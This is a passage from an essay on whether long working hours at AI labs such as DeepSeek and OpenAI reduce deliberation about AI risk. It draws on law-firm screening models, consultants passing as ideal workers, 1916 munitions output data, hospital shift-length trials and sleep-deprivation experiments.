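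Managers' wishes seem to matter a great deal at DeepSeek, despite the freedom researchers have. Liang says of his researchers that "no one manages them", but White, who has known the team since 2025, calls it a top-down organisation in which Liang makes the final decisions. LabIndex likewise describes a research team with only two levels, Liang and everyone else. A researcher there could probably spend a month studying a risk without asking permission, but would have to persuade Liang to delay a release because of it.

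DeepSeek can also control its models carefully when officials expect it. China Chatbot, which has tested Chinese models on political questions, found that DeepSeek's answers had become visibly more restricted since the leadership endorsed the company and government services adopted its models. This counts as safety work in China, where regulators hold developers responsible for their models' output. It suggests that DeepSeek's priorities affect which checks it makes at least as much as its working hours do.

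LabIndex reports that of 172 researchers who contributed to three generations of DeepSeek's models, more than 70 percent were under 30 and more than 70 percent had no doctorate. DeepSeek's staff are therefore similar in age and experience to those of labs with longer hours.

Narrow schooling is a less convincing explanation in DeepSeek's case. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart studied the 356 people credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers for the Hoover Institution in June 2026. Of the 271 whose careers they could trace, 145, or 53.5 percent, had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. But 80 of the researchers had spent time at an American institution, and only ten of the 31 who appear on all seven papers had purely Chinese careers. So most of DeepSeek's core researchers have probably studied or worked abroad, where they would have had plenty of chances to hear the arguments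 about risk.

Comparing OpenAI with DeepSeek weakens the idea that long hours are the main thing keeping AI researchers from thinking about risk. Some OpenAI staff report working 80 hours a week, yet the company tests its models before release, if sometimes in a hurry, and has shelved one because of the results. Critics couldn't find any published tests for DeepSeek's V3.2, though most people there are apparently home for dinner. The two companies differ in too many other ways for this to show that long hours are harmless. Rest might still be necessary for good judgement, and DeepSeek's staff might well use that judgement if Liang or a regulator asked them to look for dangers.

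Comparing DeepSeek with other Chinese labs would be fairer, but the visitors' accounts make that almost impossible. Xu combined what he heard into composite observations to protect people who had spoken privately. Wang noticed that researchers were open at some labs and guarded at others, but chose not to say which. So we can't tell whether DeepSeek's researchers had more to say about social risk than ByteDance's, who work until 9:30 p.m.

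People who change employers could provide a better test. Wang Bingxuan, a core author of DeepSeek's first language model, left for Tencent in late 2025, and several other prominent researchers have also left DeepSeek. If they work longer hours in their new jobs, someone could ask whether they now read less criticism of AI or raise fewer doubts about a launch. Their politics and education would be unchanged, although their pay and responsibilities would probably be different.

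DeepSeek's own hours may also change. Before it raised any money, some employees were questioning what their shares were worth. A funding round in June 2026 valued the company at about $60 billion, and Wang reports that a state fund created to finance China's chip industry was to lead the round. Investors at that scale may want more frequent releases. If DeepSeek's staff start working until 9 p.m. and its approach to testing stays the same, the short day probably had little to do with that approach.

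## Law firms that use long hours to choose their staff

For decades, large American law firms have asked young lawyers to work very long weeks, and economists have studied how the firms use those hours to decide whom to promote. The firms offer better evidence on screening in general than AI labs do. The labs differ in too many ways besides their hours for a comparison to show whether long hours screen out people with doubts.

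An associate, or junior lawyer, at one of these firms works for a salary for several years. The partners, who own the firm, then either invite her to join them or require her to leave. Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor argue in *Rat Race Redux* (1996) that partners treat the hours she has billed to clients as a sign of how hard she will work as a partner. As a result, firms demand longer weeks than even their keenest lawyers want.

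### Why partners look at hours

Partners share the firm's income, so each has a reason to let the others do the work. If 50 partners share equally and one of them stays late to earn the firm another $500, she keeps $10 of it. Partners therefore want to promote associates who will stay late anyway, but any ambitious associate will claim to be one. Founders have a similar problem, since an engineer with 0.1 percent of a startup's shares keeps $1 of every $1,000 she adds to its value.

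*Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motives* (Rebitzer and Taylor, 2010) traces the model to the economist George Akerlof, who in 1976 imagined a production line whose workers share the pay for their total output. Less hard-working people gain by joining a line of harder workers, but the harder workers lose, and the employer can't tell the two apart. So the employer runs the line at a speed that is uncomfortable for the hard workers and worse for the others, who then stay away. In the law-firm version, long hours take the place of the fast line. The two types of lawyer are equally productive and differ only in how many hours they like to work.

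An invented example shows how a firm would choose its hours. A lawyer's weekly gain is her pay minus the burden of the work:

gain = *wh* − *ch*²,

where *w* is hourly pay, *h* is hours and *c* is how much she minds working. Because hours are squared, each extra hour is harder than the last. Committed lawyers earn 120 an hour and have *c* = 1, so they would choose 60 hours and gain 3,600. The others earn 110 an hour at a different firm and have *c* = 1.25. They would choose 44 hours and gain 2,420. (The higher rate stands in for the prospect of a partnership.)

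The others could also apply to the first firm and pretend to be committed, for 120 an hour. Whether they do depends on the hours it demands:

| Hours demanded | Gain to a committed lawyer | Gain to one of the others who poses as committed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3,600 | 2,700 |
| 67 | 3,551 | 2,429 |
| 68 | 3,536 | 2,380 |

At 60 hours, the other lawyers would pose as committed, since they would gain 2,700, compared with 2,420 elsewhere. They would still do so at 67 hours, but not at 68. The firm therefore sets a 68-hour week, which is eight hours more than its committed lawyers want and 24 more than the others want. The committed lawyers dislike the extra hours but stay, because they lose only 64 each, a little under 2 percent of their gain.

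The more the firm pays compared with other employers, the longer the week it must require. If the others could earn only 100 an hour elsewhere, their gain from working there would fall to 2,000, and the firm would need a 75-hour week to keep them out. If AI labs use hours this way, those that pay far more than other employers would need particularly long weeks. But high pay and long hours can also go together simply because firms need more billable work to cover higher salaries. Equality Action Center, an advocacy group, described law firms in Washington, D.C. that raised salaries because so many associates were leaving, then had to raise billable hours to pay for the increase. A 1998 study it cites found that 43 percent of associates left within three years.

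A single firm can't easily cut its hours to 60, because it would attract lawyers from everywhere who want to work less. Rebitzer and Taylor point out that this holds even if there are few such lawyers, and that every firm would be more profitable if they all cut their hours together. The AI labs describe a similar problem, in that none of them thinks it can slow down alone.

### What lawyers said about shorter hours

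Landers and her colleagues asked associates at two large East Coast firms about their working hours and preferences, and asked partners what mattered for promotion. According to Rebitzer and Taylor, most associates said they would prefer shorter hours with correspondingly lower pay. But their willingness to work less depended on how many hours other associates worked.

That condition is the best evidence for the model. Someone who wants more free time should want it whatever her colleagues do. But if partners read short hours as a lack of ambition, going home early makes an associate look bad only when her colleagues stay. The partners' answers also fit the model, since they used willingness to work long hours as an indicator of motivation. However, the Boston Fed's *Rat Race* (1997) reports that they ranked the quality of an associate's work first.

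The survey covered only two firms, and the associates were stating a preference, not taking an actual pay cut. The survey also missed people who had already left or had not applied because of the hours, so it may understate how unpopular the hours were.

Larger but less careful surveys suggest the same. In an online poll that ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches* calls unscientific, 84.2 percent of 2,377 associates said they would accept lower pay for lower hour requirements. The most popular choice was a 20 percent cut in hours. Above the Law's *A Question for Biglaw Associates* (2007) adds that most respondents would give up the same percentage of their pay as of their workload. Of those who wanted to work 20 percent less, 15.1 percent would give up 25 or 30 percent of their pay, so they valued those hours at more than their average hourly wage. The invented example predicts this too,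 since a committed lawyer's 68th hour earns her 120 and costs her 135.

Lawyers' answers about trading pay for shorter hours vary a great deal with the question. When a survey asked more than 1,200 lawyers to tick everything they would take less money for, only 23.1 percent ticked a cut in billable hours, according to ABA Journal's *Would millennial lawyers trade pay for better work-life balance*. In another survey of about that size, 66 percent said they would consider a job with fewer hours even if it paid less, according to Legal News' *New study shows associates still aspire to partnership, despite contrary beliefs*. Considering a job doesn't commit anyone to taking it, so the lower figure is probably closer to what lawyers would do.

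Partners are much happier with their hours than associates are. Bloomberg Law's *Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours* describes a survey of more than 1,700 partners. Most seemed to think the time was worth it, even though billing more hours did not by itself predict higher pay. We would expect this if long hours drive out the people who mind them most before they become partners. But partners also earn far more than associates, and people who have endured something for years may persuade themselves that it was worthwhile.

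The model may also fit law firms less well than it did in 1996. Bloomberg Law's *Associates Feel Market Swings as Partners' Paydays Soar* (2026) reports a growing divide between partners who own a stake in their firm and partners who don't. A partner with no share of the profits can't live off her colleagues' work in the way the model describes, so a firm has less reason to screen her.

Working long hours can be valuable even to someone who never becomes a partner. Rebitzer and Taylor suggest that six years at a firm known for gruelling hours is a credential with later employers. They cite Dora Gicheva's study of people who took the business school admissions test. Among those who worked at least 48 hours a week when young, people who worked longer hours tended to have faster wage growth later. There was no such link below 48 hours. A year of 90-hour sprints at a well-known AI lab may be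 a similar credential. If it is, some of the people there plan to put up with the hours for a while and then leave.

### Parents and carers

In the invented example, *c* could be higher for many reasons, such as small children, an ill parent, poor health or a serious interest in music. The firm's 68-hour week keeps out lawyers in all these situations, even if the firm doesn't know their reasons or intend to exclude them.

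Long hours deter more women than men. Boushey and Ansel (2016), in *Overworked America*, found that 28.6 percent of Americans in legal jobs and 29.7 percent of those in management worked more than 45 hours a week in 2011–2014, compared with 3.3 percent in healthcare support. They argue that such hours can force out people who look after others, often women. Some of the people in their data who worked long hours will have been content to do so.

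In *Overwork and the Slow Convergence in the Gender Gap in Wages*, Cha and Weeden (2014) studied how long hours affect pay, using American survey data from 1979 to 2009. The data covered nearly 5 million workers, by The Journalist's Resource's count. Over those 30 years, more people overworked, defined as working 50 hours a week or more, and the hourly reward for it rose. More men than women overworked, and Cha and Weeden estimate that these changes therefore widened the gender gap in hourly pay by about 10 percent of its total size.

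*The wage premium for working long hours* (Cha, 2014) reports that in the 1970s, people who worked more than 50 hours a week earned less per hour than other full-time workers, but by the end of the 2000s they earned about 6 percent more. At that premium, someone who works 50 hours earns 32.5 percent more than a colleague who works 40, for 25 percent more time. For a couple with children, it can make financial sense for one parent to work very long hours and the other to cut back. *Women Did Everything Right. Then Work Got 'Greedy.'* (Miller, 2019) describes a married couple who both started at big law firms. Ten years later, the wife was working 21 hours a week as a lawyer for New York City.

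She was still a lawyer, so although a firm had lost her judgement because of its long hours, the profession had not. Cha and Weeden's pay data can't show how often this happens, because a wage gap can grow both when women leave and when they stay in the same firms on shorter hours. In another paper, Rebitzer and Taylor concluded that markets may provide too few short-hour jobs, especially where wages are high.

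### Consultants who only seemed to work 80 hours

A filter based on hours works only if the employer can tell how long people work. In *Embracing, Passing, Revealing, and the Ideal Worker Image* (2015), the sociologist Erin Reid found that one elite American consulting firm couldn't. She used 115 interviews, performance evaluations and data on who left. The firm had given her access because it was worried about losing women, but she found that many of the men disliked the hours too.

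The firm expected people to work 80 hours a week, travel at short notice and put clients before their families. Boston University's *How Some Men in Business “Pass” as Ideal Workers* reports that some men worked 50 to 60 hours without telling anyone and got the same excellent reviews and promotions as colleagues who worked 80. One senior manager arranged his work to ski five days a week when he could. Reid thought the firm would have fired him if he had made the arrangement official.

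People did this by choosing local clients, taking internal projects and working from home, according to the Institute for Gender and the Economy's *How men pass as the ideal worker*. Other consultants, including most of the women, asked openly for a lighter schedule. The firm often agreed, then paid them less and marginalised them. It penalised men who asked as well. Reid interviewed 64 male consultants but only 18 women, so the comparison between the sexes relies on a small sample of women. It is also unclear how many people disliked the hours, because she told Boston University that about half of the men and half of the women were happy to be ideal workers, but wrote elsewhere that a majority of the men were dissatisfied.

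The treatment of consultants who openly asked for shorter hours may matter more for deliberation about risk than who worked 80 hours. Those who did well without working the full hours had learned not to say that they wanted to work less. An engineer who asks for another week of tests is also telling her managers that her wishes differ from theirs. If a company punishes people for asking to go home at six, its staff may reasonably expect it to punish other unwelcome requests, and those who stay will include people who have become good at hiding their doubts. Managers would then hear few objections and might conclude that nobody has any.

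Reviews can also change what people spend their time on. At Reid's firm, during a stretch when staff had been meeting every night from 2 to 4 a.m., a man who arrived half an hour late for an 8 a.m. start got a poor evaluation. Rebitzer and Taylor explain the problem with a model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which a worker has two tasks and the employer can measure only one. If effort on one task can replace effort on the other, and the employer rewards the measurable task at all, the worker does best by putting all their effort into that task. An employer can easily measure attendance at 8 a.m., but not the time someone spends wondering whether a product is a good idea.

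### From similar lives to similar opinions

Long hours could narrow the range of opinion at a company. A company that prefers young staff loses experience, though it can have that preference without long hours, as DeepSeek's young staff show. Screening out people with outside duties has less obvious effects. Parents might think more about the distant future, but a parent with a mortgage may also be more afraid to annoy the boss than a single 25-year-old is, so a workforce of people without children could argue more freely.

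Selecting people who agree with the company's mission affects opinion most directly, and long hours can do this by accident. Suppose a lawyer minds long hours no more than his committed colleagues (*c* = 1), but has doubts about the firm's clients that make each hour there feel worth 8 less to him. He could earn 110 an hour elsewhere, where he would choose 55 hours and gain 3,025. With a 60-hour week, the first firm is still slightly better for him:

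112 × 60 − 60² = 3,120.

At 68 hours, his gain falls to 2,992 and he leaves. The firm lengthened its week to keep out people who wanted to work less, but in doing so it lost a hard worker who had doubts.

Higher pay can bring him back. If the firm pays 128 an hour, it has to demand 78 hours to keep the others out, but the doubter now gains

120 × 78 − 78² = 3,276

and stays. So long hours combined with very high pay may keep more doubters than somewhat shorter hours at ordinary pay. This would fit the lab researchers who told Jasmine Sun that they were worried about AI and went on building it. Rebitzer and Taylor make a related point about organisations with an inspiring mission, which can design their pay to attract people who identify with it. A charity may do so by paying little. A lab that pays $1 million a year will attract believers too, but also people who mainly want the money.

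Reid met a consultant in roughly the doubter's position. He was a partner, so years of long hours hadn't screened him out. But he called himself an agent of the seven deadly sins because he sold beer and made women "feel ugly so they'll buy more makeup". He was looking for another job.

Even if long hours make a staff more alike, this matters for safety only if similar people miss the same problems. Suppose five engineers review a model before release, and each has a 50 percent chance of missing a particular flaw. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will miss it about 3 percent of the time. If they all look in the same places, they will all miss it 50 percent of the time, and the last four reviews add nothing. Real teams will fall in between. A man and a woman with the same training may look in the same places, while two 26-year-old men from different fields may not. Cha and Weeden's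 figures on gender therefore can't show whether teams with longer hours catch fewer mistakes. To find out, researchers would have to plant known flaws and count how many each team finds.

None of these studies measures concern about AI risk by hours worked. The law-firm survey covered working time and promotion, and Reid asked consultants about their work histories, tasks, hours and goals. The claim that a 68-hour week leads to uniform opinion about AI is therefore an inference from the model and could be wrong.

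The effect could even run the other way, because some people may work very hard out of concern for the consequences. In the model, being committed means only that long hours are less of a burden. That might be true of an engineer who expects AI to cure cancer, or of one who fears what will happen if nobody checks it properly. At a lab where many people came to make AI safer, a 90-hour week might keep the most worried staff and lose the indifferent. The enthusiastic and the worried would disagree about a launch date, which is useful. But they would presumably agree that the lab should exist, since people who think nobody should build such systems are unlikely to apply, whatever the hours.

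### Whether voluntary sorting harms anyone

Defenders of long hours can reply that nobody has to take these jobs. People who like 70-hour weeks go to the startups that advertise them, others go elsewhere, and everyone gets what they want. Across the economy, too much work isn't the usual complaint. In *Work Hours Mismatch*, Lachowska, Mas and colleagues (2023) used administrative records from Washington state and found a substantial mismatch between workers who prefer long hours and employers that offer short ones, especially for low-wage workers. People who want to work less than their employers demand may be concentrated in a few well-paid professions.

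Within those professions, though, the sorting doesn't give everyone what they want. In the invented example, the firm keeps other lawyers out for the benefit of the committed ones, but even they would rather work 60 hours than 68. Kovvali and Masur (2025), in *Labor, Leisure, and Law*, add that new lawyers who hope to practise elite corporate law generally have to accept the long hours or give up that career. They think this may suit most people in the field but leads others to abandon work they would have been good at. They also argue that long hours harm people who never agreed to them. When one associate works later, her rivals for promotion have to do the same, and they all have less time for their families and civic groups.

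Customers and strangers don't agree to the hours at an AI company either. If long hours drive out the one engineer who would have objected to a release, she may be happy in her next job and the founder happy with a keener replacement, but the people the product harms had no say. If the replacement would have objected too, the sorting has done them no harm. A company could find out which is more likely by asking applicants what worries them about its product before telling them the hours, then comparing the answers of those who withdraw with the answers of those who stay. It would have to keep the answers from whoever makes the hiring decisions, or applicants would quickly learn to hide their worries.

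## Measured hours, output and errors in factories and hospitals

When a company uses long hours to select its staff, the hours also affect how those people work. Founders say longer weeks get more done, but few software companies measure output well enough to check. Factories and hospitals have counted output and errors under different working hours, often for the same workers, so differences in who takes the job affect the comparison much less.

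### Munitions workers in 1916

When the First World War began, the British government suspended limits on hours in arms factories, and weeks of 70 to 90 hours became common. A government committee on munitions workers' health then commissioned studies of what the extra hours produced. The Stanford economist John Pencavel reanalysed the records a century later in *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014).

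His main data come from a large factory in the Midlands, where an investigator followed four groups of workers for about a year. The groups included 140 women, 56 men and 15 youths in total, all making parts for shells. Each of the 122 weekly observations gives a group's average hours and output. The hours range from 24 to 72.5 a week and exclude meals, absences and interruptions. Most of the workers earned piece rates, so the factory had good reason to count what they made, and they didn't know that researchers would look at the figures. Their hours varied with the army's demand for shells, and also with holidays, illness and shortages of material.

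Up to 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Beyond that, Pencavel's estimate is

*X*(*H*) = *X*(49) + 126.1(*H* − 49) − 4.53(*H* − 49)²,

where *H* is weekly hours and *X* is weekly output on the factory's index. Each extra hour adds less than the one before, and output peaks at about 63 hours. A 56-hour week produces 661 points more than a 49-hour week, and a 70-hour week produces 649 more. The last 14 hours therefore add nothing. The table sets output in a 49-hour week at 100.

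| Hours a week | Weekly output | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 100 | 100 |
| 56 | 110.7 | 96.9 |
| 63 | 114.2 | 88.8 |
| 70 | 110.5 | 77.3 |

Few observations lie beyond 63 hours, so the fall after the peak is uncertain. Pencavel concludes more cautiously that output hardly responds to hours above 60. The bend at 49 hours is also imprecise. He chose that point because it fitted the data best and because many countries adopted a 48-hour week soon after the war.

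Much of the loss seems to come from working on Sundays. When Pencavel compared weeks of equal length, output was 858 points lower in those that included Sunday work, and the peak moved from 63 hours to 68. He calls this a loss of about 10 percent, but it is between 13 and 14 percent of an average week's output. On this version of the curve, a 70-hour week that includes Sunday produces about 290 points less than a 56-hour week that doesn't. Working 70 hours in six days would produce about 565 points more than the 56-hour week, a gain of 9 percent of an average week's output for 25 percent more time.

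Pencavel also writes that a 48-hour week with no Sunday work produced 1.4 percent more than a 70-hour week that included Sunday work. But his own coefficients imply that the 70-hour week produced more, by about 680 points, or 11 percent of average output. He seems to have subtracted the Sunday penalty from the first curve, which he had estimated without it. The corrected gain is still small for 22 extra hours of work.

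A 996 week with two hours of breaks a day comes to 60 hours of work and leaves Sunday free, so it is shorter than the week at which output peaks on either curve. On these curves, the sixtieth hour adds between a fifth and just over two-fifths as much output as an ordinary hour, so a founder who pays a fixed salary would still gain from it. The seven-day weeks that some startups advertise look worse, and the 80- to 100-hour weeks that some lab researchers report are longer than any week in the data.

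For another group of munitions workers, 43 women who cut heavy shell forgings to length, output rose with hours in almost a straight line. They worked between 25 and 63 hours a week, but most worked fewer than 49, which may explain why their output did not rise more slowly at longer hours. Pencavel concludes that the relationship between hours and output varies with the worker and the job. His figures may also understate fatigue, because they leave out workers who were at home ill from long hours, and because people may push themselves harder in a war.

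In a second paper, *Recovery from Work and the Productivity of Working Hours*, Pencavel examined whether workers had time to recover before the next week began, and found that long hours also lowered output in the weeks that followed. A manager who judges a sprint by the team's output at the time will therefore overrate it.

### Call-centre agents

Making shells in 1916 was repetitive physical work, so a modern office makes a useful comparison. In *Working Hours and Productivity*, Collewet and Sauermann (2017) studied 332 agents at a Dutch mobile phone company's call centre from 2008 to early 2010. A planning department set each agent's hours from forecasts of customer demand, so agents had little chance to work longer on days when they felt sharp. The study could also compare each agent's longer and shorter days.

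When an agent's hours rose by 1 percent, the number of calls they answered rose by only 0.9 percent. At that rate, doubling a shift from four hours to eight would bring 87 percent more calls (2^0.9 ≈ 1.87). The slowdown was greater for agents in their first year. It was smaller over a week than over a day, presumably because people recover overnight, and it disappeared when breaks were counted as working hours.

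Longer days also brought slightly better service. Fewer customers called back within a week, and agents needed to make fewer follow-up calls. Agents may have worked more slowly and carefully, or learned during the day how to solve that day's problems.

The agents averaged only 4.6 hours a day and 17.7 hours a week on calls, so the result doesn't show that tired people judge better. Collewet and Sauermann expect fatigue to be much stronger in full-time staff, but they can't confirm this with their data. The result suggests that speed and quality can move in opposite directions as the day goes on, so changes in output may be a poor guide to changes in judgement.

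### A Boston trial of shorter shifts

The evidence on mistakes is better for hospitals. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) reports a randomised trial in two intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Interns, who are doctors in their first year after medical school, normally worked every third night, with shifts of up to 34 hours and a total of 77 to 81 hours a week. The experimental schedule limited them to about 16 hours at a stretch and 63 a week. Each intern worked the normal schedule in one unit and the experimental schedule in the other.

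Doctors followed the interns day and night for 5,888 hours and recorded suspected errors. Two other doctors, who didn't know which schedule the intern had been on, then rated each case. An error counted as serious if it caused harm or could easily have done so. Interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule, compared with 100.1 on the shorter one (a patient-day is one patient in the unit for one day).

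The largest difference was in diagnostic errors, such as misreading a test or missing something in an examination, which were 5.6 times as common on the traditional schedule. They are probably the closest medical equivalent to an engineer misreading an odd test result, but the numbers are small. The rates of 18.6 and 3.3 per 1,000 patient-days work out at about 24 errors on the traditional schedule and three on the other. A 2023 review, *The effects of resident work hours on well‐being, performance, and education*, wrongly applies the 5.6 figure to all medical errors, which were 36 percent more common on the traditional schedule.

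The same research group measured the interns' sleep in *Effect of Reducing Interns' Weekly Work Hours on Sleep and Attentional Failures* (Lockley, Cronin and colleagues, 2004), which followed 20 interns through both schedules. The interns kept sleep logs, which the researchers checked against recordings of brain activity and other signals during sleep, according to a summary by the National Academy of Medicine. The interns' actual work hours fell from 84.9 to 65.4 a week, and they slept 5.8 hours more per week. During nights on call, their attention lapsed less than half as often.

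The interns slept for only 30 percent of the time they gained. They spent the other 13.7 hours a week awake outside the hospital. If AI staff used the extra time in the same way, a shorter week might reduce isolation more than fatigue.

The trial made several changes at once, however. It ended 24-hour shifts, cut the weekly total and added a fourth intern to each team of three. The extra intern kept the amount of cover almost the same:

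3 × 84.9 ≈ 255 hours a week, and 4 × 65.4 ≈ 262.

The hospital therefore let interns rest more without giving them more patients. It also scheduled an hour's overlap each evening so that one intern could brief the next under a senior doctor's supervision. Few employers who shorten the working day do all of this.

### Three larger trials

In 2011 the body that accredits American medical training banned shifts of more than 16 hours for first-year doctors, without setting firm limits on their workload or providing money for extra staff. Two national trials then compared that rule with a flexible one that allowed longer shifts. Both trials kept the existing limit of 80 hours a week, so they tested the effects of longer shifts but hardly tested those of longer weeks.

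The FIRST trial (2016) randomly assigned some surgical training programmes to flexible schedules. Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020) report in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* that the trial found no difference in deaths or serious complications, and that the accrediting body allowed 24-hour shifts again in 2017 because of it. They note that first-year surgical trainees spend less than half their time in the operating room, so their fatigue may have had little chance to affect those outcomes. Doctors on the flexible schedules were less satisfied with their rest, but no less satisfied with their jobs.

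The iCOMPARE trial (2019) did the same in internal medicine and found no difference in deaths. Landrigan and colleagues think it was too small to be conclusive, though they had a stake in the argument because their own earlier trial had found a benefit. A better reason for doubt is that the two groups of doctors did not differ in chronic sleep loss, sleepiness or alertness. If long shifts didn't make these doctors more tired, the trial can't show whether tired doctors harm patients.

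ROSTERS (2020), which Landrigan also led, was supposed to confirm the Boston result. Six children's intensive care units each spent eight months on a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more and eight months on one with shifts of at most 16 hours, in random order. The trial covered 7,099 admissions, and observers again followed the doctors around the clock. On the schedule with shorter shifts, the doctors worked 61.9 hours a week instead of 68.4, slept almost four hours a week more and did better on tests of alertness.

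They also made more serious errors, 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79.0. After adjustment for differences between the units and the order of the schedules, the error rate was 53 percent higher. But results varied widely between units. Errors rose at three units, by 51 percent at one and almost sixfold at another. They barely changed at two, and fell by 76 percent at the sixth.

Reviews that pool the hospital research don't resolve the conflict. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* (Daitch, Poran and Leibovici, 2025) combined 108 studies and found lower 30-day mortality with shifts of 16 hours or less. This result comes mostly from observational studies, many of which compared patients before and after a change in the rules, over years when medicine was also improving. Without the studies that ran for more than five years, the benefit outside surgery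 disappeared. The randomised trials alone showed no significant effect on deaths, though the estimate was slightly higher with shorter shifts.

### Why the trials disagree

The hospitals in ROSTERS shortened shifts without adding enough doctors. Each doctor had 8.8 patients on the shorter schedule, 31 percent more than the 6.7 on the longer one. Errors fell only in the unit that started with the fewest patients per doctor and rose only in the three that started with the most. Charles Czeisler, the trial's senior author, said in Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts* that one unit had ten patients per doctor before the change and that a further increase could bring it "to a breaking point".

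This explanation fits the pattern across the six units, but Landrigan and colleagues could not confirm it statistically. When they adjusted for patients per doctor as a continuous number, the shorter schedule appeared to cut errors by 46 percent. When they sorted the numbers into four groups, the apparent cut was 26 percent, and with three groups the schedule appeared to raise errors by 32 percent. Czeisler told the hospital's press office that the adjusted result was a 50 percent reduction. French guidelines on intensive care staffing, *Formal guidelines from an expert panel* (2025), report no difference after adjustment. Landrigan's team calls the analysis exploratory, and both claims are more definite than it allows.

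The benefit of rest depends on who does the work that the rested person no longer does. The ByteDance manager's workload stayed the same after his Sundays became free. A study of nurses, cited by Collewet and Sauermann, offers some independent support. It found that quality of care fell after laws restricted compulsory overtime, and attributed this to changes in how hospitals used permanent and temporary staff.

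The most common objection to shorter shifts is that they require more handovers. A doctor who goes home after 16 hours has to explain each patient to someone who hasn't met them, and details get lost. In ROSTERS, handovers rose by about 25 percent overall. They rose at all six units, including the one where errors fell by three-quarters, so they can't explain much of the difference between units. Handovers also rose in the 2004 trial, but errors fell. The supervised hour of overlap in that trial may have helped, though ROSTERS found no clear link between a unit's handover routine and its results.

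Supervision helps explain why more errors need not mean more deaths. Interns on the traditional schedule in Boston made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days. Someone caught 70 of these before they reached a patient, and another 45 reached a patient but did no visible harm. The remaining 21 hurt someone, compared with 16.5 on the shorter schedule, according to American Medical News (2004). The difference in harm could easily be chance, because the trial had only an 11 percent probability of detecting a 25 percent difference. A trial that counts deaths has even fewer cases to compare, and most of those patients would have died whatever the interns did.

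*Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* (2014) warns against treating errors and deaths as the same outcome. Landrigan's trial in Boston found that tired interns make more mistakes, while FIRST and iCOMPARE found that their patients are no more likely to die. Both findings could be correct, in which case the hospital would be relying on colleagues to catch and correct the extra mistakes.

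The trials also don't separate the effects of long shifts from those of long weeks. On the longer schedule, the doctors in ROSTERS slept less than four hours in a quarter of all 24-hour periods, even though they averaged seven hours a night (49.1 hours a week). Someone working the same 68 hours over six days of about eleven hours each could sleep seven hours every night.

Evidence on long weeks themselves is weaker, though it mostly points the same way. The 2023 review mentions a British study in which junior doctors made fewer errors on a 48-hour week than on a 56-hour one. Pencavel cites an American survey of more than 10,000 workers in which those who worked at least 12 hours a day had a 37 percent higher injury rate, and those who worked at least 60 hours a week had a 23 percent higher rate. Overtime doubled hospital nurses' odds of making at least one error, according to *Safe limits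 on work hours for the nursing profession* (2024). Nobody assigned these workers or nurses to their hours at random, and a ward that needs overtime is probably short of staff, which could itself lead to errors.

*The Impact of 12‐Hour Versus 8‐Hour Shifts* (2026), a review of intensive care nurses, found no consistent advantage for either length. Nurses often preferred 12-hour rosters but weren't necessarily less tired on them. According to the review, changing the length of a shift usually also changes the number of night shifts, consecutive shifts and days off. A 12-hour day by itself may therefore matter less than how many come in a row and how much time people have to recover.

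### Applying the results to AI development

The hospital trials apply more closely to the last days before a launch than to an ordinary 72-hour week. The five Codex engineers who worked until 4 a.m. and came back for an announcement at 8 were in much the same state as an intern after a long shift. An engineer who leaves work at 9 p.m. six days a week and sleeps for seven hours is not in that state, and no trial has tested that schedule.

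An AI company can also shorten hours more easily than a hospital can. Patients need a doctor at 3 a.m., so shorter shifts mean more handovers and either more doctors or more patients for each. Most tests on an unreleased model can wait until morning. If the company postpones the launch, the same engineer can finish the tests in shorter days without a handover. If it keeps the date and sends people home earlier, it repeats the mistake in ROSTERS. To keep the date safely, it would need about one more tester for every three, the ratio at which the Boston hospital added interns, and the new testers would have to know the work.

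Colleagues may be less likely to catch mistakes at an AI company than in a hospital. The Boston trial changed only the interns' hours, not those of senior doctors and nurses, and colleagues caught about half of the interns' serious errors in time. During a sprint, the people who would catch an engineer's mistake may be working the same hours towards the same deadline, and a startup with six employees may have nobody else to check the work.

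AI companies will also find it harder than factories and hospitals to learn from their mistakes. A munitions factory could count its output every week, and a doctor may discover a wrong dose within hours. The effects of a poor decision about a model may not show for months, by which time the company has released two more models and people no longer remember who was tired when the decision was made. Even with weekly counts, most factory owners before and during the war seem not to have noticed that they could cut hours without losing output. The economist John Hicks, whom Pencavel quotes, thought the idea had probably never occurred to them. An AI company that counts commits and launches but not good decisions is less likely to notice if the same is true of its own hours.

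The errors measured in hospitals also differ from misjudgments about AI risk. The hospital trials counted departures from good care, on which two doctors could usually agree, while reasonable people may disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release, even years later. An intern who orders the wrong drug errs within a treatment that someone else chose, but deliberation about risk includes asking whether to go ahead at all. None of these studies measured whether tired people ask that less often.

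A company could get round the delay by using old cases. It could take the results from a model whose faults have since come to light, remove anything that identifies the model, and ask testers what they would investigate before release. Half the testers would do this in the last week of a sprint and half after several days off, with the same amount of time and the same number of cases. That would measure how well tired people notice a problem. It wouldn't show whether they would ask to postpone a launch three days away, because nobody would have anything to lose by speaking up about an old model.

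## Experiments on sleep loss, hurry and moral attention

Hospitals that shortened doctors' shifts often also gave each doctor more patients, so the trials couldn't show the effect of rest alone. Laboratory researchers can keep people awake without adding to their work, or hurry people who have slept well. None of their subjects had to decide whether to release an AI model, and most of the tasks were small and artificial. But the experiments help show which kinds of thinking suffer, and whether tired or hurried people notice that a choice has a moral side.

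### Short nights and missed nights

Laboratories have mostly studied total sleep deprivation, in which people miss at least one whole night. One reason, according to the review *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation*, is that total deprivation often produces large effects faster than a series of short nights does. People who work long weeks are more likely to have short nights, which researchers call sleep restriction, and some lose no sleep at all. An engineer with a short commute and no children, for example, can work 72 hours a week and still sleep enough.

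In the best-known experiment on short nights, published in 2003, Hans Van Dongen and his co-authors randomly assigned 35 healthy adults to spend four, six or eight hours a night in bed for two weeks. They kept another 13 awake for three nights in a row. Every two hours during the day, the subjects took a ten-minute test of how quickly they responded to a signal. The researchers counted responses slower than half a second as lapses, and also tested working memory and mental arithmetic.

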